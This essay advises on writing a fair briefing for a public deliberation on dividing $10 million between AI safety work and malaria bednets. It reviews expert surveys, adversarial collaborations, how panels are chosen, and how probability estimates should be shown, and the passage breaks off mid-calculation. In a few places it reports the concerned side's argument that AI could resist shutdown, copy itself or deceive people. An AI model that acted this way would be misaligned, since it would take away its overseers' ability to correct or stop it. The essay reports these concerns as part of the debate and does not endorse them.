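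Experts may not have reached their views independently. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both the concerned and the sceptical group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. They think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to react to real news, not because of pressure to conform. Even so, if a hundred researchers have largely learned from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. Dividing a forty-minute briefing in proportion to expert support would also give a view held by one specialist in ten only four minutes, perhaps too little to explain it to someone new to AI.

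### Where the sides say they part

The remaining rule gives most of the space to the points that divide the sides. It wastes little time and shows participants why informed people disagree, which a count of opinions can't do. The briefer has to know those points to use the rule, and two groups of opponents have tried to identify them together.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study for the Forecasting Research Institute over eight weeks in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours exchanging arguments online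 and in video calls, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31.

The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

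Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups, because each could summarise the other's best arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI capable of things like copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The concerned group's other top cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that would settle one side's doubts would often not change the other side's views.

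The groups were much closer on other questions, which means much of their dispute is about speed. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

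The study has weaknesses as a model for a briefing. Open Philanthropy, which funded it, also recommended some of the concerned participants. The sceptics had to read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, so the extra teaching mainly presented the concerned side. That makes it more striking that the sceptics hardly changed their views. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

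Other adversarial collaborations have also produced few conversions. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had shifted anyone's beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The other attempt produced a text that both sides signed. In July 2025, people from the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kokotajlo and two colleagues revised with Narayanan and Kapoor until everyone was satisfied. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement, including that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that AI must not control critical systems, and that it would be dangerous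 if AI improved very rapidly in secret.

They also described their disagreements. Kokotajlo's side expects companies to reach "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. If alignment fails, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on other controls, which Kokotajlo's side expects to stop working as AI becomes superhuman.

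The joint statement is more useful to a briefer than a neutral party's summary because each side has accepted the other's wording. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is also meant to make polarised debates productive, but its proposals come from one team and do not commit the rival camps to anything. Still, the statement has only two parties. Nobody who puts present harms first helped to write it, and its agreements are not a consensus of the whole field.

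The main problem with giving space to points of disagreement is that they may not be the points that matter to participants. Suppose again that $10 million spent on nets saves 2,000 lives. To save as many lives in expectation, the same money spent on AI safety work would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by one in four million. If the sceptics' 0.12% is right, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the money would have to remove about one part in 4,800 of the total risk. If the concerned group's 20% is right, one part in 800,000 would be enough. Either way, the choice between nets and AI safety work depends heavily on what $10 million of safety work can achieve, and a briefing about when superintelligence will arrive could leave that out.

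A sensible briefer would combine the rules by stating the common ground once, giving each side equal space on each point that affects the choice, and adding a sentence on how informed opinion is spread. This takes more judgement than simply giving each side equal time, so the briefer should publish the reasons for choosing those points.

### An equal briefing on the bednets

The donor is asking about two uses of money, and even a fair account of the AI dispute covers only one of them. Suppose the programme has three speakers: a concerned researcher, a sceptic and a malaria doctor. Each speaks well for 20 minutes. Participants hear one case for AI safety work, one against it, one for bednets and none against them. The programme therefore favours bednets, even though every speaker had equal time.

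Removing the sceptic would bias the programme the other way. It would be better to ask the same questions about both options: what the money would buy, what could go wrong, whether somebody else would pay for it anyway, and how sure anyone is of the answers. The doctor need not pretend to doubt that nets prevent malaria deaths, since that would be false balance. The real doubts are about how many extra lives another $10 million would save if other donors already supply most villages, or if local mosquitoes resist the insecticide.

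The briefings on AI and malaria can be equally good without being equally long. Participants who have slept under bed nets for years need less explanation of nets than of AI. But if the organisers spend two days on AI and half an hour on malaria, people may reasonably infer that the donor thinks AI matters more. The organisers could reduce this effect by teaching the basics of AI in a separate session, before anyone mentions the money, and then giving the two options equal time.

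The sceptical account of AI is also not an argument for bednets, because a participant could accept everything the sceptic says and still give some of the money to AI safety. Kapoor and colleagues want to spend effort on resilience, and one sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Facts and positions that go out of date

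A claim about what AI can do may have been true two years ago but be false by the time participants hear it. Including such a claim "for balance" misinforms them.

Such claims go out of date quickly, even when both sides accept them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The joint statement of November 2025 predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 AI had solved open problems in mathematics. A briefer who copied that prediction because both sides had agreed on it would be wrong.

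The rule applies equally to claims that make AI look more dangerous or more advanced than it is. The rejected research papers that Kapoor and colleagues describe are evidence about particular systems at a particular time. The briefer should give the date of the test and check for a newer one shortly before the event.

People's positions change as well. By the time of *Common Ground*, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, and two colleagues had moved theirs from 2031, one to 2033 and the other to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in an earlier post why they didn't discuss recursive self-improvement much, but by November 2026 the first item on their research agenda was measuring progress towards it. A briefing that quoted either side's old position would give participants a view its holders have since revised.

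Asking a chatbot to summarise each side's views is risky. For *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked leading models, without web search, how two well-known risk-concerned writers think AI systems should be treated. Most answers were similar and misstated the writers' views. The question was about AI's moral status, not catastrophe, but a briefer who relied on a chatbot could easily repeat the same kind of mistake.

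### A specimen passage

The following passage could open a printed briefing for the donor's participants, after a short session on what AI is.

> Researchers who disagree about much else agree that the companies that make AI cannot yet be sure it will always do what people want. Some researchers expect AI to become better than people at almost everything, perhaps within ten years, because it will help to build better AI. They think it could then resist being switched off, since that would stop it from doing whatever it was trying to do. They think people could lose control of it, and everyone could die. Other researchers expect AI to change the world more slowly, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. They think there will be time to notice dangers and guard against them. They also think that nobody has shown that AI would try to harm people, and that killing everyone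 would be very hard. The money could pay people, many of them in rich countries, to work on making AI safer. If the danger is real and the work succeeds, it could help to protect everyone, including people here. If the danger is small or the work fails, the money will achieve little. The money could also buy mosquito nets for families in this country. Nets prevent deaths from malaria, especially among young children. If other donors would have bought the nets anyway, or if mosquitoes here resist the insecticide, the money will achieve less. Some people worry more about harm that AI already does, such as helping thieves to cheat people. This money would not pay for work on that.

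The passage begins with common ground so that nobody mistakes an agreed fact for one side's claim. Each account then gets three sentences, all using "expect", "think" or "in their view". Saying that the concerned researchers "fear" losing control while the others "think" there will be time would have made one side sound emotional and the other calm. The concerned account is slightly longer because its argument has an extra step. Without the sentence about switching AI off, participants would not know why a machine might hurt anyone.

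The briefing leaves out electricity, the sceptics' favourite comparison. In a village that still has no mains power, it would suggest that AI will take generations to arrive, while a comparison with mobile phones would suggest a few years. Either comparison would influence participants more than the argument it was meant to illustrate.

"Everyone could die" is blunt, but it contains no story or number. Explaining where any probability came from would take more text than the passage itself.

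Half the printed copies should put the sceptics first. Koehler found that people were more inclined to think economists agreed enough to guide policy when the comment from the economist who accepted the statement came first, with average ratings of 3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale. The other measures showed no effect of order, so this result may be due to chance, but reversing the order takes almost no effort.

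The last two sentences of the passage are the easiest to attack. A campaigner against present harms could accuse the briefer of mentioning the problem only to dismiss it. But without them, a participant who had lost their savings to a fraudster using AI might vote for AI safety, believing it would catch the fraudster. To find out whether readers still misunderstand "work on making AI safer" in this way, the briefer has to ask them. The people whose views the passage describes should check it too.

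## Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and who should choose

The specimen passage attributes both accounts of AI to "researchers", a word that covers people who know very different things. The briefer has to decide which researchers to consult before writing such a passage, and somebody has to decide who will speak to the participants in person.

### What different experts know

At least five kinds of expertise are relevant to the donor's question. Engineers who build AI systems know what those systems can do now and what tends to go wrong in training. That helps them predict the next year or two, but not how governments would respond to a far more capable system. Safety researchers study how AI might deceive people or resist control. Most of their experiments use today's models, so they have to extrapolate to systems that don't exist yet. Many presumably entered the field because they were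 already worried, so their worry is weaker evidence than it looks.

Forecasters have practice at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, and anyone can score their past forecasts. Most of those forecasts concern events a few years away, though, rather than whether humanity survives to 2100. Economists and historians of technology know why inventions take a long time to change ordinary life, but past inventions may mislead them if AI removes the obstacles that slowed those inventions. A nurse or a parent in a malarial district knows whether families use bed nets and what a month of illness costs them.

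Participants need to consider whether AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, whether people could control it, what $10 million would change, and how much all this matters compared with children who are ill now. Each expert is a layperson on most of these questions, and everyone is a layperson on the last, which is why the donor is asking the public.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert" in *Experts* (2001). An expert in the strong sense has a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in a field and the skill to answer new ones. An expert in the weaker sense knows the evidence and what prominent people make of it, but may still be wrong about the main questions. Nobody can yet tell who has true beliefs about AI catastrophe, so the briefer can only look for experts in the weaker sense. This still rules out a sceptic who can't explain instrumental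 convergence and a concerned researcher who has never considered why a new drug takes years to reach patients.

### Why AI experts disagree

Many AI specialists might fail it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether experts disagree partly because they know different things. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short articles and rated the statements again.

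The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would come to protect itself. Safety researchers agreed less than academics that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29 on a five-point scale compared with 2.93.

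Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both. A briefer reporting what "most AI experts" think could therefore make them sound worried or fairly relaxed by choosing which result to quote.

Respondents knew much less about safety research than about machine learning in general. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

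The correlation doesn't establish that. People who take a danger seriously have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first argument silly stop reading. The same pattern can appear in sound and unsound fields, since climate scientists know more climate science than climate deniers do, and astrologers know more astrology than astronomers do. The articles barely changed anyone's ratings, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied could summarise the concerned side's arguments and were still unconvinced.

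The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey gives the briefer a good reason not to treat "AI expert" as a single qualification. An engineer may never have studied the risk argument, and the safety researchers in Field's sample knew slightly less about standard machine learning than their colleagues did.

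### A novice facing two experts

Goldman defines a novice as someone who would not trust any opinion they had in a field, and asks how such a person can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The donor's participants will be in this position once they have heard from both a concerned researcher and a sceptic. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests, and their track records.

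A novice can seldom check the premises of an expert's argument, but can notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other never does, and can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may only be a sign of coaching. In debates about AI, skill at answering objections is weak evidence of expertise, since both camps have had years to prepare answers to each other's usual arguments. Participants who listen through an interpreter may be judging the interpreter's fluency rather than the speaker's.

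Credentials help even less. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work in the same area. Field cites Bengio among those who think intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and LeCun as putting the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. Prizes can help participants dismiss a crank, but they don't help them choose between Bengio and LeCun.

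Counting the experts on each side seems more promising, and Goldman uses probability theory to work out when it helps. Let H be the claim that advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe. Suppose an expert called X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. A novice who learns that X believes H should then triple the odds of H. If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply the odds again, by this ratio:

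P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, the ratio is 3 and the odds have risen ninefold in all. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Agreement also adds nothing if it comes from one person, or a thousand, who would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true.

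In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady disputes the general principle. He accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might add some evidence, for example if the follower chose carefully whom to follow. Either way, a statement that "hundreds of researchers" hold a view is hard to interpret, because many concerned researchers have read the same essays and worked at the same few organisations, and many sceptics rely on the same few critics. The briefer should therefore add how the researchers came to hold the view.

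Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check an astronomer's prediction. Some AI forecasts can be checked in the same way. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on the mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is a reason to give less weight to anyone who is confident that progress will be slow. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction, and a person can be right about how quickly AI improves but wrong about whether it would try to seize control.

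### Interests on every side

Participants can often use Goldman's remaining kind of evidence, the experts' interests, without technical knowledge. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large is a reason to check who funded the research, although the companies may have sponsored better drugs.

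Employees of AI companies often own shares in them. They could gain by playing down the danger, which might keep regulators away, or by playing it up, which might make their product sound powerful. Participants who know that an engineer owns shares therefore still don't know which way to correct for it. Safety researchers' interests are clearer. Many of these researchers depend on funders who think the danger is serious, and their field would shrink if everyone decided that it wasn't. Sceptics have books, reputations and consulting work that depend on their being right. A mosquito-net charity wants money for nets, and the doctor it sends may run the programme that would distribute them.

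An interest can also bias a whole field. Goldman warns that a research community competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders. Its members would then agree with one another, which would look like confirmation. So the briefer shouldn't ask only safety researchers to check a safety researcher's claims, or only aid workers to check a net charity's.

Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who know anything about either subject, so the briefer has to rely on disclosure and choose people whose interests differ. Disclosure can be incomplete. Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel's first report contained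 no declarations from individual members. It named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. They add that none of this is evidence of capture.

The critics also had interests, which they disclosed. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. A similar two- or three-sentence note about each of the donor's experts would be enough if it covered who pays them and what they would gain from each way of dividing the money.

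### What lay panels do with expert claims

Participants may care less about such notes than the briefer expects. In *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, Rountree (2021) studied recordings of two panels that met in Oregon in 2012. On each panel, 24 randomly chosen residents spent five days on a proposal that the state was about to put to a vote, then wrote a one-page statement for voters. One proposal would have allowed private casinos, and the other would have given schools the money from a tax refund for companies. Both sides sent teams of advocates, and the panellists also chose background witnesses from a list that gave each person's job, affiliations and known position.

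Both panels began by writing long lists of what makes information reliable, and these included neutrality. Over time, they came to give the most weight to whether somebody could verify a claim. When opponents of the casinos said that the state had agreements with Native American tribes to keep private casinos out, a panellist said, "I want a hard copy." A state official supplied an example. The panellists read it and decided, over the tribal advocates' objections, that it contained no such promise.

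Bias mattered less. One group agreed that a possible witness from an education association was "very biased" but still saw reasons to call the person, who knew about school budgets and would speak for a side the group had heard little from. The group was more suspicious of a former police chief's claims about casinos and crime, mainly because the chief had offered no evidence.

Each side had an economist, but their forecasts conflicted, and one panellist called such numbers "a scientific wild-assed guess". In its final statement, the panel told voters that economists disagreed about the long-term effects. It also voted to change "would" to "could" in a sentence about harm to tribal casinos.

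This is mostly encouraging, since the panellists read documents and didn't simply believe whoever had the better title. But the same standard would favour the nets in the donor's exercise. The malaria doctor can show prices and trial results, while the AI researcher can show laboratory tests but can only forecast that what they found will lead to a catastrophe. Participants who judged as the Oregon panels did would conclude that nets save lives and that AI could be dangerous. That may be the right way to weigh the evidence, but it may also penalise any danger that has never happened before, however good the reasons for expecting it.

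Rountree also points out that a claim only had to seem verifiable, and that the panellists didn't always check it. Some of them defended one claim as factual because it came from a named institute. A briefer could exploit this by attaching an impressive reference to every sentence. It would be better to ask the experts how each of their claims could be checked, and to have them admit it when one can't be. Rountree's findings are one scholar's reading of two panels on economic questions, so they are only a rough guide to how people would handle a question about human extinction.

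### Two international bodies

Two large bodies have already had to choose experts on AI risk for an audience that includes people on every side. The *International AI Safety Report* began with a summit of governments in Britain in 2023, and its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts. Governments nominate an advisory panel but don't choose the writers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first edition, under which the Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording.

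The Chair, Bengio, is well known for being worried about AI, but the writers of the 2026 edition include Kapoor and Bommasani, and the senior advisers include Narayanan as well as prominent risk-concerned scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor argued in his contribution for looking at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. An organiser with strong views can therefore still pick capable opponents, but only the organiser's good judgement ensures that this happens.

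The 2025 edition of the report also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly because the United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. That decision left less space for the views of people who put present harms first, regardless of who was on the team. The donor could accidentally do the same by inviting a fair mix of experts but asking them only about extinction.

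*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the first report, lists the experts whom governments nominated. Many are professors, but others are officials from the Turkish industry ministry, the Emirati Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the US Department of Commerce. Japan's nominee worked for Sony. Ireland's nominee described the role as a conduit to the country's AI experts (Silicon Republic, *‘The stakes are high’*, 2025). By 2026, the report no longer named the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, among the nominating countries.

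The United Nations chose its panel differently, starting with an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, the Secretary-General put forward 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026, with at most two from any nationality. Members include researchers from Ethiopia, Uganda and Burkina Faso. The American government still complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reported, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records Ukraine's concern that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest.

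Neither body makes it easy to see who disagreed. Advisory panel members who still objected to a near-final draft of the first Safety Report could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, and the 2024 interim version had a section called "Differing views". The contents list of the 2026 edition has no such section, which could mean that the objectors were satisfied or didn't bother to have their views noted. A disclaimer in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues think this obscures disagreements that the panel is supposed to document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested including notes of dissenting opinions. The donor's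 experts should also be able to record their dissent, in a few lines each at the end of the briefing.

It would also be a mistake for a briefer to cite the two bodies as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least three more members of the UN panel have advised on the Safety Report. By Goldman's reasoning, this overlap means the second body's agreement adds less evidence than it appears to.

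### Filling five seats

Suppose the donor wants five experts to help write the briefing and answer participants' questions. The table shows whom three selection rules might produce.

| Rule | Likely panel | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival parties nominate | Two AI safety researchers, a malaria doctor, a manager of net deliveries, and an economist whom both parties accept | Anyone chosen to doubt either option |
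| The country's government nominates | The head of the malaria programme, a health economist, a technology official, a computer scientist and a science adviser | Probably anyone who studies AI catastrophe |
| A random draw from authors of AI papers | Five machine-learning researchers, most of them academics | Anyone who knows about malaria, and probably any safety researcher |

Under the first rule, an AI safety charity and a net charity name two people each and agree on a fifth. Each charity knows its own best speakers, and neither can complain that an opponent picked them. But the safety charity has no reason to nominate an AI sceptic, and the net charity might do so only if it were willing to use one of its own seats. If the parties were instead the two sides of the debate about AI, the panel would have two concerned researchers, two sceptics and perhaps a doctor, with nobody to question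 the case for nets. The organiser therefore shapes the panel by deciding who counts as a party.

Government nominees would know the country, and participants might trust them more than visitors from California. But the malaria programme would probably handle the nets, and an official may not feel free to contradict a minister.

A random draw protects the donor from suspicion of picking friends, but it works poorly for five seats. If 43% of AI authors think catastrophic risks are overstated, as in Field's sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least four of the five will fall on the same side of that question. If 9% are safety researchers, the chance of drawing none is about 62%, and the true chance is probably higher because Field sought out safety researchers. With 100 seats, these imbalances would mostly even out, but there would still be no malaria doctor, because the pool contains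 none.

Participants could also choose the experts themselves. The Oregon panellists chose sensibly, but from a list someone else had made. A person who has just learned that AI exists can't notice that a name is missing from such a list, and is much better placed to choose a witness on malaria.

The donor would do best to use different rules for different seats. The concerned researchers could name one person and the sceptics another. The third seat could go to someone who has evaluated AI safety grants but receives none, since the choice depends so much on what the money would achieve. The donor could fill the fourth by drawing at random from researchers who have published on malaria in that country, who are likely to know where nets work and where they fail. Participants could fill the fifth at the end of the first day, from a list with names added by both AI camps and a local health group.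 They might choose an economist to explain the odds, or a nurse from the next district.

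## Which probability estimates to show, and in what form

Whoever the donor chooses for those seats, participants will probably ask the AI experts how likely a catastrophe is. The specimen passage does not answer that question. A briefer who answers it can choose from many published figures, and that choice could influence how the $10 million is divided more than anything else in the briefing.

### The newest estimates

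The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel last forecast the risk of catastrophe in May and June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). A catastrophe was defined as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

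| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. The institute's summary gives only medians, so a briefer who wants the mean or the spread needs the full results.

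These figures are hard to put in a briefing. They aren't about extinction, since a catastrophe that just met the threshold would leave more than seven billion people alive. They are also conditional, and nobody can combine the columns into one overall risk without knowing how likely each scenario is. In an earlier LEAP report, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the best match. That is not the probability of rapid progress, so it would be a mistake to multiply 10% by 23%. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and corrected the wording after critics objected.

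The other regular source is the survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads it, ran a new round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 round to compare researchers with chatbots.

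### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey round. The respondents were 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Random subsets answered one of three questions about extinction. The basic version asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of power by humanity. A second version named the cause as human inability to control advanced AI, and a third added a deadline of 100 years.

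| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of several ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median was 10% when the question named loss of control and 5% when it didn't, and naming it had also doubled the median in the 2022 round. A briefer can therefore choose either figure from the same survey. Perhaps a named cause makes the event easier to imagine.

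The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in roughly equal numbers, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, in an overview written with the institute, gives the medians for extinction caused by AI:

| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
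| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The medians do not show how widely the estimates vary. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven people, six of them superforecasters, put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among everyone else, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. A mean of such answers would mostly reflect how many people gave high ones.

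These forecasters had a briefing too. The background notes for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Nobody knows how far this pulled the answers towards 5%, but the donor's briefer would have to avoid this kind of influence.

### Whose estimate, of what, by when

A briefer using only the tournament can correctly report the median estimate of extinction risk as either one in a million, the superforecasters' figure for 2030, or 3%, the AI experts' figure for 2100.

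The severity of the event matters about as much. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. Estimates are much higher for less severe events. In the 2026 LEAP round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate the probability and severity of 24 AI risks, from everyday harms to possible catastrophes, so a figure from that study may describe something far milder than extinction. A briefing could cite LEAP to say that "experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not", but participants would naturally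 assume this meant the disaster the donor's money is meant to prevent.

People who work on existential risk give higher figures than AI researchers in general. At a summit for them in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At the low end, a later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites users of the forecasting website Metaculus, whose mean for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. Chatbots are not a neutral source, and a briefer who asks one for "the expert estimate" may pass on a number that no expert gave. The 241 language models in the November 2026 comparison put the risk at 10%, twice the researchers' median on the same question.

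The institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did equally well overall, so past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe. Both groups underestimated AI progress. That might be a reason to raise all the 2022 figures, but, as with the Olympiad forecasts, it is only weak evidence about danger.

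Remarks by individual researchers are the worst material for a briefing, because the conditions attached to them get lost. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two such remarks. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even a critic of such figures can alter one by accident. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science as putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines later describes this as a chance of destruction by 2030. The remark dates from September 2026, so the second deadline is about six years too early.

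### Median or mean

The surveyed researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Five experts who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce the same two figures. Raising the highest answer from 60% to 95% would raise the mean to 23%, but lowering the lowest from 0.1% to one in a million would barely change it. An ordinary mean is therefore much more sensitive to very high estimates than to very low ones.

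Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root. For the original five answers, it is 3.4%. A tenfold difference affects it equally at the top and bottom of the scale, so the second change would lower it to about 0.9%. But a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, and the tournament had seven such answers.

The median best describes what a typical expert thinks. The mean is better for someone who wants to calculate expected lives and considers each expert equally likely to be right, because it gives full weight to the possibility that the worried experts are right. Participants in the donor's project are unlikely to calculate anything, so the median is the better choice for a briefing, as long as it is shown with some measure of the spread.

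A briefing that shows a range of estimates has to state what the range means. "1% to 20%" could mean that some experts say 1% and others 20%, or that every expert is unsure where in that range the truth lies. Participants might respond to disagreement among experts by looking for the one they trust most, but that would be pointless if every expert were unsure across the same range.

### A worked comparison with bednets

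The figures in this example are stipulations, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that $10 million of AI safety work removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk of an event that would kill all 8.2 billion people. The expected number of lives saved is

8.2 billion × the probability of the event × the fraction of the risk removed.

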